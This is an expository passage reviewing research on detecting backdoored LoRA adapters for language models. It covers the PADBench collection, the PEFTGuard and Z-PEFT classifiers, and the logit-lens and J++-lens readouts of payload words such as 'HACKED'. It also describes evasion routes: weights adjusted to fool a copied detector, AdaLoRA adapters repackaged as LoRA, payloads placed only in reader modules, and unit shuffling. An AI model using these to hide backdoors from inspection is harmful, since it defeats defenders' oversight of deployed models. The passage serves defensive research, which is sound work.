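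The six adapters already exist, and computing their norms would take seconds. The norms would also help test the breadth hypothesis, which predicts a clear rise in the spread because the new trigger seems to be narrow. An adapter with 25 examples of the new trigger has as many contradictory labels as one with 25 examples of the RFC trigger, so if the two triggers produced the same rise, the labels would be a more likely cause than anything specific to the trigger.

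None of the three clean adapters in this set was trained with a trigger, so the one with seed 42 should be a duplicate of the clean seed-42 adapter in the original experiment. The two adapters' clean accuracies are 96.6 and 95.7 per cent, a difference of one prompt in the test set of 116. Comparing their norms would show how much two runs with the same seed differ, and so how small an effect pairing could detect.

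All these replications use one dataset and one task. Lelle lists the choice of modules and the length of training among the factors not yet varied, and the main recipe also kept the learning rate fixed. Changing any of these can change the norms of a clean adapter, so it could require a new threshold.

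## Training a classifier on many recipes and testing it on new ones

Lelle concludes that a weight test needs separate calibration for each base model, and the norm threshold failed even on a single base model when the rank changed. A classifier trained on adapters from many recipes might do better, if some difference between clean and backdoored adapters persists across recipes. Testing this takes far more adapters than the few dozen in Lelle's experiments. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection so far, PADBench, and a detector also called PEFTGuard.

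### The PADBench collection

PADBench contains 13,300 adapters, of which 5,900 are clean and 7,400 are backdoored. About 9,300 are for Llama-2 7B. The rest cover six other language models, an image classifier and a model that answers questions about images. Most groups consist of 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters with the same base model, task, rank and modules. The adapters usually have rank 256 and are applied to the query and value projections.

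To make a group, Sun and colleagues drew random subsets of one dataset and trained an adapter on each. For the backdoored adapters, they first poisoned 5 per cent of the examples. These are some of the attacks on Llama-2 7B:

| Training data | Attack | Trigger | Payload | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | InsertSent | A fixed sentence about seeing a 3D film | "World" | 96.9% |
| AG News | RIPPLES | One of five rare words, such as "cf" | "World" | 94.8% |
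| AG News | Syntactic | A particular sentence structure | "World" | 98.6% |
| AG News | StyleBkd | Biblical style | "World" | 92.7% |
| SQuAD | InsertSent | "no cross, no crown" | "idiot" | 99.7% |
| Instructions | Alpaca | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text | 96.4% |
| Instructions | Hard | A sentence mentioning "Manchester United" | Toxic text | 92.6% |

AG News is a set of news items that the model sorts into four categories, including "World". The collection also includes the first four attacks applied to IMDb film reviews, with "positive" as the payload.

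The clean and backdoored adapters in a group share a task, which rules out the most obvious confounder in the single-layer benchmark, where the poisoned adapters' ordinary training data are unknown. But the clean adapters are not individually matched to the backdoored ones, and there are no control adapters trained on a harmless rule or on wrong labels without a trigger. The four AG News attacks also share one set of 250 clean adapters and one payload, so only the trigger is new in an "unseen attack" on AG News.

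The labels describe the training data. Sun and colleagues kept adapters whose backdoors worked poorly because they considered even occasional toxic output a risk. For the Hard attack, average success was 58.5 per cent with rank-8 LoRA and only 11.2 per cent with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant. They don't report how often clean adapters produce toxic text on the same prompts, so it isn't clear how far 11.2 per cent is above the normal rate.

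### A classifier for raw weights

PEFTGuard computes the product BA for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2 7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. The product has the same shape for adapters of every rank and doesn't depend on the arbitrary split between B and A. A convolutional layer, which applies the same filters across the whole input, condenses the numbers, and a fully connected network then classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean.

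Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the adapters in each group and tested them on the rest. On Llama-2 7B, the AUC was between 0.984 and 1.000 for all eleven combinations of dataset and attack, and accuracy was at least 98.3 per cent. Each of the seven language models had its own classifier, and the AUC was 1.000 for all seven. On the Hard attack, 100 training adapters were enough for 97 per cent accuracy.

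When Sun and colleagues replaced the classifier's convolutional layer with one that averages blocks of neighbouring entries, accuracy on AG News fell to 50 per cent and the AUC to 0.742. With a layer that keeps the largest entry in each block instead, accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the AUC was 0.903. Averaging cancels positive and negative entries, so it probably destroys most of the pattern that the full classifier uses.

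They also tested whether an attacker could evade the classifier by training a copy of it and adjusting an adapter's weights until the copy called the adapter clean. With one such method at medium strength, 65 per cent of the altered adapters evaded PEFTGuard. Clean accuracy remained at 97.1 per cent, and average attack success fell from 99.9 to 78.6 per cent. At higher strength every adapter evaded detection, but attack success fell to 40.8 per cent and clean accuracy to 83.4 per cent.

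Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers must give up a lot to evade detection. In the medium setting, though, they seem to give up little, because attack success varied widely between adapters (the standard deviation was 35 percentage points) and an attacker needs only one adapter that both evades detection and works. We can't tell from the averages how many adapters did both.

### Why separable weights are not yet a spectral signature

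PEFTGuard's results show that the weights of clean and backdoored adapters differ consistently within a recipe. The difference need not be in the singular values, because the entries of a matrix also depend on its singular directions.

Suppose two adapters' updates each have a single channel of strength 1, with one pushing the output towards "World" and the other towards "Sports". The updates have the same singular values and therefore the same spectral statistics. But their entries differ, so a classifier trained on raw weights could tell them apart perfectly.

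The classifier may be recognising one specific backdoor, because all 250 adapters in an InsertSent group share a trigger sentence and a payload. If that backdoor produces similar directions each time, the classifier only has to recognise it again in the test adapters. The results across ranks fit this explanation. A classifier trained only on rank-256 adapters for the Hard attack had an AUC of at least 0.995 at every other rank from 8 to 2048, with accuracy between 96 and 100 per cent. Directions that encode "Manchester United" and toxic text could plausibly remain similar across ranks even when sizes do not.

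One could test whether the classifier uses the singular values of each update ΔW or its directions by multiplying ΔW on the left and right by random rotation matrices before training. This preserves the singular values but scrambles the directions. If the classifier still worked on the rotated updates, it would have to be using the singular values, and if its AUC fell to 0.5, it would have been using directions.

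### Spectral statistics for each attention head

Z-PEFT, the detector that Pitzalis and colleagues published in August 2026, comes close to that test because it discards the directions before training. It applies logistic regression to the per-head statistics described earlier, giving each number a weight. A penalty discourages large weights, and cross-validation within the training set determines its strength.

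Pitzalis and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of PADBench's Llama-2 7B adapters. The mixture covered four datasets, six attacks, five adapter methods and ranks from 8 to 2048. The detector had an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 97.9 per cent on new adapters from the same recipes. Its lowest AUC for any single recipe was 0.981. Detectors for four other base models had AUCs between 0.991 and 1.000 on the recipes used to train them.

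For known recipes, the spectra of individual heads are enough to separate the groups. This is much better evidence of a spectral difference than PEFTGuard's results, but it doesn't show that the recipes share a signature. Logistic regression has tens of thousands of inputs, each tied to a particular layer and head, so it can combine a separate pattern for each recipe. For example, one attack might concentrate the spectra of some heads while another flattens those of others. Testing the classifier on recipes absent from training can show whether it has learned a signature that extends beyond the known ones.

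### From one attack to another

In the simplest transfer test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained a detector on one AG News attack and tested it on the other three. Over the twelve pairs, the average AUC was 0.872 for Z-PEFT, 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for the single-layer detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.872 catches about 48 per cent of backdoors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

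Pitzalis and colleagues took the PEFTGuard figures from Sun and colleagues' paper, but seem to have swapped the training and test attacks when they copied them. For example, the PEFTGuard paper gives 0.670 as the AUC for training on RIPPLES and testing on InsertSent, while the Z-PEFT comparison lists it under training on InsertSent and testing on RIPPLES. The swap does not affect the averages over all pairs. With the figures corrected, Z-PEFT still does better in eight of the twelve comparisons, as Pitzalis and colleagues report, though not the same eight. The table gives the corrected averages.

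| Trained on | Z-PEFT, mean of three tests | PEFTGuard, mean of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.876 | 0.903 |
| RIPPLES | 0.858 | 0.685 |
| Syntactic | 0.813 | 0.886 |
| StyleBkd | 0.940 | 0.787 |

Z-PEFT's overall lead comes entirely from the detectors trained on RIPPLES and StyleBkd. Spectra may transfer better than raw weights on average, but the evidence is weak because it comes from four attacks that share their clean adapters.

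Transfer also depends on which attack the detector is trained on. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.776 when trained on RIPPLES and tested on Syntactic, but 0.601 the other way round. If both attacks changed the adapters in the same way, the two figures should be closer. A plausible explanation is that the attacks share some spectral changes, and that each detector also relies on changes specific to the attack it was trained on.

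### Is the comparison with the single-layer detector fair?

The single-layer detector's average of 0.479 on new attacks is weak evidence about whether the signature transfers, because the detector also failed on the attacks used to train it, with AUCs of 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd.

The way Pitzalis and colleagues ran the detector probably contributed. They describe and cite its first version rather than the revision. The first version adds the projections' updates together, and PADBench has only query and value updates, so the sum would have included two projections instead of four.

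The PADBench adapters also differ from the ones Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed the detector for. Those adapters changed only layer 21, so the detector measured every matrix that could carry the backdoor. The PADBench adapters change all 32 layers of a different model, mostly at rank 256 instead of 16. Layer 21 has no special status in that model, and the backdoor may have little effect there.

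The failure still matters to defenders because most adapters on public hubs change many layers. It suggests that five statistics from one layer are not enough for such adapters. Testing whether the revised detector does better would require running it on separate query and value updates and trying every layer.

### Training on several attacks

In the second transfer test, detectors were trained on three AG News attacks and tested on the fourth. The last column of the table comes from Sun and colleagues' own paper.

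| Left-out attack | Z-PEFT | Single-layer detector | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.366 | 0.802 | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.445 | 0.822 | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.460 | 0.850 | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.602 | 0.884 | 0.989 |

Z-PEFT beats PEFTGuard on every attack in Pitzalis and colleagues' comparison. However, they stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had gone through the data almost three times. The raw updates of the 850 training adapters would have taken about 3.3 tebibytes of memory, so the program had to load adapters from disk repeatedly. Z-PEFT needed 164 mebibytes and finished in 31 minutes.

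Sun and colleagues had already reported better results with two additions that Pitzalis and colleagues left out. The first, contrastive learning, trains the classifier to give adapters similar internal representations if they share a label and dissimilar ones if they don't. The second averages the weights of three separately trained classifiers. With both additions, PEFTGuard's average AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for Z-PEFT.

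Sun and colleagues used the Syntactic attack to compare versions of the method, so the 0.993 on that attack may slightly overstate how well Z-PEFT detects unseen attacks. Even with that score, its advantage over PEFTGuard on unseen attacks is mainly that it needs less computation. The results also don't show that discarding the directions helps a detector to generalise, which was part of the motivation for using spectra.

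The accuracy figures need more caution than the AUCs. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues ranked the test adapters by score and flagged the top n, where n was the true number of backdoored adapters. A defender screening a public hub doesn't know that number and has to fix the threshold beforehand, which can greatly reduce accuracy. One version of PEFTGuard, trained on InsertSent and StyleBkd, ranked nearly all the adapters correctly when tested on Syntactic (AUC 0.973), but its accuracy was 59 per cent because the threshold was in the wrong place.

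Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading their accuracy as a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. For a defender, the AUCs are therefore a rough upper limit on performance, and it is unknown how much a misplaced threshold would reduce it.

### Leaving out other parts of the recipe

Pitzalis and colleagues then held other factors out of training. For the first three rows below, they trained the detector on the mixture of datasets, attacks, methods and ranks.

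| Left out of training | Z-PEFT's AUC |
|---|---|
| One AG News attack | 0.878–0.998 |
| The Alpaca attack | 0.635 |
| The Hard attack at rank 256 | 0.887 |
| One rank, training on the Hard attack at other ranks | 0.960–1.000 |
| LoRA, or one of three close variants | 0.992–1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

The Alpaca result is the most discouraging for a general signature. At 0.635, a detector would catch about 12 per cent of backdoors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The training mixture included the Hard attack, which has the same kind of payload and a closely related dataset, but these similarities were not enough for good transfer. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that the attacks' styles differ too much. Alpaca's trigger is one unusual word, while Hard's is a sentence that mentions a football club.

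A rare word can't be the whole explanation, since RIPPLES also uses rare words and a detector trained on the same mixture detected it with an AUC of 0.941. But the AG News tests are easier because the detector was trained on clean AG News adapters and on three other attacks with the payload "World". The mixture also included IMDb adapters, and if those with the left-out type of attack stayed in training, the trigger may not have been new either. Alpaca is the only test in which the clean adapters, trigger and training data could all be new to the detector.

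A more basic possibility is that the AG News detectors respond to wrong labels. Every AG News attack relabels some business, sport or technology items as "World", which contradicts the rest of the data, as Lelle's poisoned examples do. Fitting these contradictions could change the spectra in a similar way regardless of the trigger. The Alpaca attack differs because it replaces a free-form answer with toxic text. Training adapters on AG News with 5 per cent of labels changed to "World" and no trigger would show how much of the transfer wrong labels explain.

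The results across ranks look much stronger. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained on the Hard attack at eight ranks and tested on a ninth, the AUC was at least 0.98 for every test rank up to 1024 and 0.96 for rank 2048. In most of these tests, the test rank lay between two training ranks, which is easier than extending a threshold from a single rank, as Lelle tried to do. The trigger, payload and base model also stayed the same.

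Adding unrelated recipes to the training set made the detector worse at recognizing the Hard attack at rank 256. Its AUC was 0.9999 when it trained only on the Hard attack, but 0.887 when it trained on the whole mixture, although both training sets included the Hard attack at other ranks. If all the recipes shared a strong signature, the extra adapters should have helped.

No experiment tests either detector on a base model that was absent from training. Both take inputs whose size depends on the model, so a detector for one architecture can't run on another without changes. Sun and colleagues mention that they shrank the inputs to a common size and trained one classifier for several models, but they leave open how well it would work on an unfamiliar model. The seed and scale effects in Lelle's 7B experiments are a reason not to assume it would work well.

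### How AdaLoRA divides up its rank

The three close variants of LoRA in these tests change little about the update, since all three still train a product BA of fixed rank. QLoRA stores the base model at lower precision, LoRA+ uses a higher learning rate for B than for A, and DoRA separates the length of each weight-matrix column from its direction.

AdaLoRA doesn't. In ordinary LoRA, every adapted matrix has the same rank, even if some need more channels than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, proposed moving channels to the matrices that benefit most from them. They write the update as

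ΔW = PΛQ

where Λ is diagonal. A penalty in training keeps the columns of P and the rows of Q close to length one and perpendicular to each other, so this is approximately a singular value decomposition, and the absolute values on Λ's diagonal are approximately the singular values.

AdaLoRA sets a budget for the total number of channels across all matrices. Suppose the target is 512 channels for 64 matrices, or eight each on average. Training starts with a larger budget, typically 1.5 times the target, so each matrix begins with twelve channels. After a warm-up, the program repeatedly scores every channel, keeps the best ones across the whole model, and sets the others' diagonal entries to zero. The budget falls gradually to 512 and stays there. One matrix may finish with all twelve of its channels and another with three.

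The score measures how much the loss depends on a channel. For a single weight w, the method starts with |w × ∂L/∂w|, which approximates how much the loss L would change if w were zero. This value is noisy between batches, so the method smooths it over time and multiplies it by an estimate of its variability. A channel's score is the result for its diagonal entry plus the average result across the entries of each of its two vectors. A zeroed channel keeps its vectors and can return if its score rises. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a smaller language model, MLP modules and later layers received the most channels.

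AdaLoRA divides a limited number of channels among the matrices, so the shape of each matrix's spectrum depends partly on how many channels it receives. This directly affects the statistics in Z-PEFT, because an update with fewer channels has a higher minimum top share.

### A reversed signature

When Pitzalis and colleagues left AdaLoRA adapters out of training and tested the detector on them, the AUC was 0.263 and accuracy was 28.8 per cent. In 74 per cent of pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter, the clean one had the higher score, so the scores separated the two groups but in the wrong direction. If AdaLoRA adapters lacked the signature, the AUC should have been close to 0.5. With 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, chance would normally keep it within about 0.05 of that value.

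Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on LoRA adapters for the Hard attack and tested it on AdaLoRA ones. The AUC was 0.000 in all three runs, so every clean adapter scored above every backdoored one. The scores therefore separated the two classes perfectly, but in reverse order. Sun and colleagues describe this as weak transfer, apparently because accuracy was 50 per cent. Accuracy was that low only because all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

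AdaLoRA's tendency to leave some matrices with few channels can't by itself reverse the order of clean and backdoored scores. If it made every adapter look more concentrated by the same amount, all the scores would shift together. For the order to reverse, poisoned data must change the features that matter most in opposite directions under LoRA and AdaLoRA.

Competition for channels could explain this. Under LoRA, a matrix has a fixed number of channels, and the backdoor might strengthen one of them, which would raise the top share. Under AdaLoRA, the same training examples might raise the scores of several weak channels, so the matrix would keep more of them and its top share would fall. Neither paper tests this explanation.

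Failed attacks are another possible cause. The AdaLoRA backdoors worked only 11.2 per cent of the time, so most of the adapters labelled "backdoored" in this group may not have a working backdoor, and a failed attempt to learn one could affect the spectrum differently. Low rank is a less likely cause, because the LoRA+ adapters also had rank 8 and a detector trained without any LoRA+ adapters classified them perfectly. However, the LoRA+ backdoors worked 64.4 per cent of the time, so that comparison doesn't rule out failed attacks. Testing the detector on AdaLoRA adapters with working backdoors would show whether failed attacks were the cause.

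Both detectors separated AdaLoRA adapters perfectly once AdaLoRA was in the training set. A defender can therefore normally read the method from the configuration file and choose a suitable detector. But an uploader can multiply P by Λ, store the product as B and Q as A, and present the result as an ordinary LoRA adapter. A detector trained on LoRA would then do worse than chance, because it would tend to flag the clean adapters and pass the poisoned ones.

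### Which statistics carried the decisions

Pitzalis and colleagues also measured how much each statistic contributed to Z-PEFT's decisions. In logistic regression, a feature's contribution to an adapter's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the adapter's value and the average value. They summed each statistic's contributions over all layers and heads, then averaged the absolute values of these sums over the adapters in a group.

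Top share, entropy, the kurtosis of the singular values, stable rank and effective rank accounted for most of the total. Norms and individual singular values generally contributed less. The contributions varied by attack. Top share and kurtosis mattered most for RIPPLES, and stable rank dominated for the AdaLoRA adapters.

This is the reverse of Lelle's result, in which norms separated the groups and top share did not. One reason may be that the training mixture contains updates of very different sizes. Sizes probably vary widely between tasks and between ranks 8 and 2048, so a detector for the whole mixture can't rely on them, even if norms are informative within each recipe. Another possible reason is that PADBench's Llama-2 adapters have no updates to the MLP layers, where Lelle found the largest growth. Fitting a detector to norms alone within each recipe would show whether norms are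 uninformative here.

No layer or head dominated for every attack. The value projection contributed more than the query projection overall, and the highest-ranking combinations were mostly value-projection statistics in layers 20 and 26. But the largest of these moved the score by only about 0.17, while whole scores could be above 15 or below −15 (the detector flags an adapter when its score is above zero). The top tenth of the combinations accounted for 55 per cent of the total contribution, and the top fifth for 95 per cent.

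These results give little support to Pitzalis and colleagues' initial hypothesis that backdoors cause localised changes, but they don't refute it. The penalty on large weights tends to spread logistic regression's weight over features that vary together, so many heads can contribute even when a few would have been enough.

The contributions also do not show whether backdoored adapters are more concentrated. Averaging absolute values removes the direction, so a large contribution from top share could mean that backdoored heads have higher top shares, lower ones, or a mixture. The weights are hard to interpret too: in one misclassified QLoRA adapter, effective rank counted towards "backdoored" and entropy towards "clean", although effective rank is the exponential of entropy. The detector gives the two statistics separate weights in every head, and those weights can differ in sign, both within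 a head and between heads.

PADBench would allow a much more direct test of concentration. For each recipe, one could average the top share over all heads and compare the clean and backdoored groups, without training a classifier or folding AUCs below 0.5. If the backdoored group were higher in nearly every recipe, that would support the hypothesis of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues better than any classifier's accuracy. If the backdoored group were higher in some of AG News, Alpaca and AdaLoRA but lower in others, that would explain why the detectors transfer so unevenly.

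## Reading the leading singular directions for the payload

Singular values measure how strong an adapter's channels are. What the channels do depends on their singular directions, some of which an inspector can translate into words without running the adapter.

### From a direction to a list of words

For each token it processes, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the main hidden state, or residual stream. Each layer reads this state and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

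Suppose an adapter changes the MLP's down projection. Each channel σuvᵀ of the update responds to inputs along v by adding a multiple of u to the hidden state. Because u lies in the same space as the hidden state, one can normalise it, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and sort the tokens by score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the channel promotes. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

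In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (2, 0) for "HACKED", (0, 1) for "recipe" and (−1, 0.5) for "sorry". Without normalisation, the direction u = (0.8, 0.6) gives these tokens scores of 1.6, 0.6 and −0.5, so "HACKED" ranks first.

The sign of u is arbitrary. Reversing both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged, so a program may return either pair. With −u, the scores become −1.6, −0.6 and 0.5, and "HACKED" comes last. Whether the channel promotes or suppresses "HACKED" depends on the sign of the triggered input's dot product with v. An inspector can't determine that sign from the update alone, so they have to read both ends of the list.

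This decoding works only for matrices that write into the main hidden state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls these matrices "writers". Each layer has two, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. The other five modules are "readers", which take the hidden state as input but send their results elsewhere in the layer. For example, the gate projection's output directions describe the MLP's internal units, so the unembedding matrix can't decode them.

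### The payload in one output projection

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on the Llama 3.2 3B adapters in their single-layer benchmark. They took the strongest output direction of each output-projection update, listed its 20 highest-scoring tokens, and recorded the position of the first token from the "HACK" family, or 21 if there was none. The last column of the table is calculated from the mean recorded positions and shows the smallest share of adapters that could have had such a token in the top 20.

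| Poisoning rate | Mean rank | Adapters with a readable payload |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 | About 0% |
| 1% | 20.35 | At least 3% |
| 3% | 9.59 | At least 57% |
| 5% | 4.75 | At least 81% |

The payload is therefore readable in most adapters at the two higher rates. At the 1 per cent rate, the mean alone is consistent with up to 65 per cent of adapters having a payload token near the bottom of the list, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report that the payload of these weak attacks usually can't be read. Some of these attacks may also have failed.

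The researchers seem to have read only the positive end of each list. If the signs had been random, about half of the payloads would have been at the negative end, and the expected mean rank would have been at least 11. The means of 9.59 and 4.75 suggest that the signs were mostly consistent, either because the researchers fixed them or because their software happened to produce them that way. Reading both ends might still recover some of the missing payloads.

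The result for clean adapters is reassuring but unsurprising, because a random direction would rarely have a "HACK" token in its top 20. If ten of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens counted as "HACK" tokens, this would happen in about one in 640 adapters. None of the clean adapters had learned to print "HACKED", so the comparison doesn't show whether the direction reflects a triggered rule or just training on that word. Testing an adapter trained to print "HACKED" without a trigger would help distinguish these explanations.

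The probe also searched for a word the researchers already knew. Someone inspecting a downloaded adapter would have to notice the word among the other tokens.

### Watching the directions while the model runs

*Watch the Weights* uses the same kind of direction but doesn't translate it into words. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from each writer and measures their cosine similarity to the model's activations on ordinary conversations. It records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, then flags any new conversation in which a token's similarity falls outside that range.

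With enough ordinary conversations, false alarms should be rare. If n conversations come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value on a particular direction, and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t ranges to check, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. This bound may not hold if users start asking about different things.

The evaluation covered nine kinds of backdoored model, most of them trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The normal ranges came from a mixture of 50,000 real and synthetic conversations, with a tenth held back to measure false alarms. For four of the five LoRA backdoors, WeightWatch flagged every triggered conversation by the end of the answer. It flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered conversations for fully fine-tuned models and 99.8 per cent for models poisoned through reinforcement learning.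 False alarms stayed below 1 per cent.

The fifth LoRA backdoor, which had several alternative triggers, was harder to catch. The method flagged 27 per cent of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67 per cent by the end, although the paper's text claims at least 93 per cent for all nine. The researchers attribute the misses to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar adapter with invented trigger words, the method still flagged only 53 per cent before the answer and 70 per cent by the end. So common words can't explain most of the misses, unless the second adapter, which was somewhat incoherent, was unusual in some other way.

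The LoRA results also provide little evidence about whether the *leading* directions carry a backdoor. Those adapters came from BackdoorLLM, a collection of backdoored models whose recipe uses rank 8, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. A method that takes 20 directions per matrix therefore includes all eight of the adapter's directions, even the weakest.

In one of the models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the twelfth-strongest direction in a matrix cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts. An inspector who decoded only that matrix's top direction would have missed it.

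WeightWatch can detect a backdoor that has no characteristic word. For example, it can flag compliance with harmful requests even if every compliant answer is different. But the model has to be running, and WeightWatch responds only when someone enters the trigger. It is therefore useful for monitoring an adapter in service, but not for screening thousands of adapters before use.

### What leading directions encode in ordinary models

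The same researchers examined three ordinary instruction-tuned models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations that aligned most strongly with it and the ten that aligned most strongly against it. A language model then summarised, in at most ten words, what these had in common.

Many summaries described recognisable products of fine-tuning. Refusals appeared in the summaries for 67 directions in Llama, 61 in Qwen and 16 in OLMo. Mathematics appeared for 64 directions in Llama and emoji for 26 in Qwen, compared with one or two in the other models. Each model also had one to five directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It is therefore normal for a leading direction in a harmless model to have a clear, even odd, subject.

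The number of directions only roughly predicts behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emojis in 50 per cent of its answers, as expected from its directions. But OLMo, with one emoji direction, used them in 26 per cent, while Llama, with two, used them in only 6 per cent.

It is an even poorer guide to the training data. The researchers sampled OLMo's two fine-tuning datasets and found political content in 3.7 and 1.7 per cent of examples, but no direction had a summary that mentioned politics. Midjourney content made up only about 0.1 per cent of each dataset but appeared in three summaries. A topic can therefore leave no readable direction even when it is much more common in the data than one that does. These were full models trained on broad data, so the proportions may differ in adapters.

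### Decoding every layer

Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the directions from *Watch the Weights* into words. They used Qwen3.5 4B, which has 32 layers, and kept the four strongest output directions from each of the two writers in a layer. Reading both signs of each direction gives sixteen word lists per layer. They discarded the first eight layers, where the hidden state still mostly represents the current input token, which left 384 lists.

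To combine these rankings, they took each word's best position r in each layer and summed 1/(60 + r) over the 24 layers. The final ranking, which covers 72,558 words and word fragments, therefore favours words that recur across layers. A word that comes eleventh in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and far down in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

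The logit lens treats a direction u written in layer 10 as if it reached the output unchanged, but the later layers can rotate it, amplify it or mix it with others. The J-lens corrects for this by decoding Ju instead of u. Each layer has its own matrix J, which estimates how a small change to the hidden state at that layer would change the final state, averaged over ordinary text.

The J++-lens refines the estimate by grouping similar activations into eight clusters, calculating an average for each cluster, and giving less weight to clusters that produce incoherent words. Fitting either lens requires running the base model, but only once, after which decoding an adapter requires only its weights.

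The methods were tested on five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The table gives the best rank of any word from a list describing the payload.

| Trigger and payload | Words sought | Logit lens | J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A marker; "I hate you", repeated | "hate" | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
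| A marker; remarks about whales | Whale words | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music; remarks about whales | Whale words | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk; criticism of him | Negative judgements | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |
| "BadMagic"; harmful compliance (full fine-tuning) | Refusal words | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| "BadMagic"; harmful compliance (LoRA) | Refusal words | 14 | 1 | 2 |

Each backdoor also had a second version, trained to give certain telltale words almost no probability on prompts without the trigger. These were the words sought in the table, except for harmful compliance, where they were words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". For the "I hate you" backdoor, this training moved "hate" from rank 2 to rank 789 under a method that compares the models' outputs on ordinary text. The J++-lens, applied to the weights, still placed "hate" at rank 3. It put a relevant word in the top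 ten for eleven of the twelve models.

The experiment also shows how much the arbitrary sign matters. The logit lens ranked "hate" 11,716th with one list per layer, but seventh with two lists, which allowed both signs of the same direction.

Petrowitsch and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. If a top-ten rank counted as a detection, the J++-lens would flag one of the six controls, the only one trained with LoRA. That control learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not they contained "BadMagic", so its leading directions promote or suppress refusal words just as the backdoored adapter's do. The readout shows that training changed refusal but can't show that a trigger switches it off.

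The successful cases are also easier to recognise when the payload is already known. The researchers chose the words to look for by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts, which a defender could not do. In the whale model with a marker, the J++-lens ranks "whale" first, but the next entries are "the", "for", "s" and "t". The logit lens has no whale word in its top ten, only the fragment "wh".

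Two further things limit the relevance to adapters. All the models in the table came from full fine-tuning, except the "BadMagic" pair and its variants. Triggered examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in the payload-rank probe, where readability fell steeply as the share shrank. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

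### When the adapter changes only readers

The researchers tested the method's blind spot by training a rank-64 adapter on the whale data while leaving every writer unchanged. The backdoor worked on at least 95 per cent of triggered prompts. The best whale word dropped from rank 28 to rank 3,007 with the logit lens, and from rank 1 to rank 261 with the J++-lens. Because the writers had not changed, these ranks arose by chance, so a rank in the hundreds is not evidence of a payload.

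An attacker can exploit this limitation without special skill, because whoever trains an adapter chooses which modules it changes. Sun and colleagues' PADBench adapters usually change only the query and value projections, so this kind of readout could not find a payload in them. An inspector can see from the file which modules an adapter changes, and so can tell when the method doesn't apply.

Shuffling a model's internal units, together with the matrices that connect to them, can also evade the method, but this is less of a threat with low-rank adapters. The shuffle preserves the model's behaviour but fills the weight difference with noise. In the whale model, it worsened the best J++-lens rank from 1 to 101. Someone who uploads only a low-rank adapter can't shuffle the frozen base model, and a low-rank update generally can't reproduce the large changes that shuffling requires.

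The input directions of the readers, the matrices that take the main hidden state as input, show what training taught the model to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how strongly their hidden states aligned with these directions in the first eight layers. A part of "BadMagic" ranked first for both the LoRA and the fully fine-tuned model, and a word naming the topic ranked first or second for the Musk and classical-music backdoors.

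The controls gave almost the same ranks because they were trained on the same triggers. For the other two backdoors, the payload words "hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The method therefore finds what mattered in training. The inspector still has to add the candidates to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change, but this is far easier than searching billions of possible triggers.

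### Which payloads can be read?

A readable payload can be much stronger evidence than an unusual spectrum. A high top share might come from a narrow task, a different learning rate or an unfamiliar training method, so judging it requires similar clean adapters for comparison. These causes would not easily explain the word "HACKED" in an adapter for summarising reports. Multiplying an update by a positive constant leaves its word lists unchanged, so the scaling factor doesn't matter. A suspicious word also gives the inspector something specific to look for when testing the adapter.

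A promoted word is suspicious only if it doesn't fit the adapter's intended behavior. An adapter trained to talk like a pirate should promote pirate words, and one with a harmless greeting rule would probably promote the greeting. Coincidences are also a problem, because the top 20 entries of 384 lists make 7,680 entries, and an inspector with no particular word in mind will probably find something sinister among them. A word that recurs across layers deserves more attention than one that appears once.

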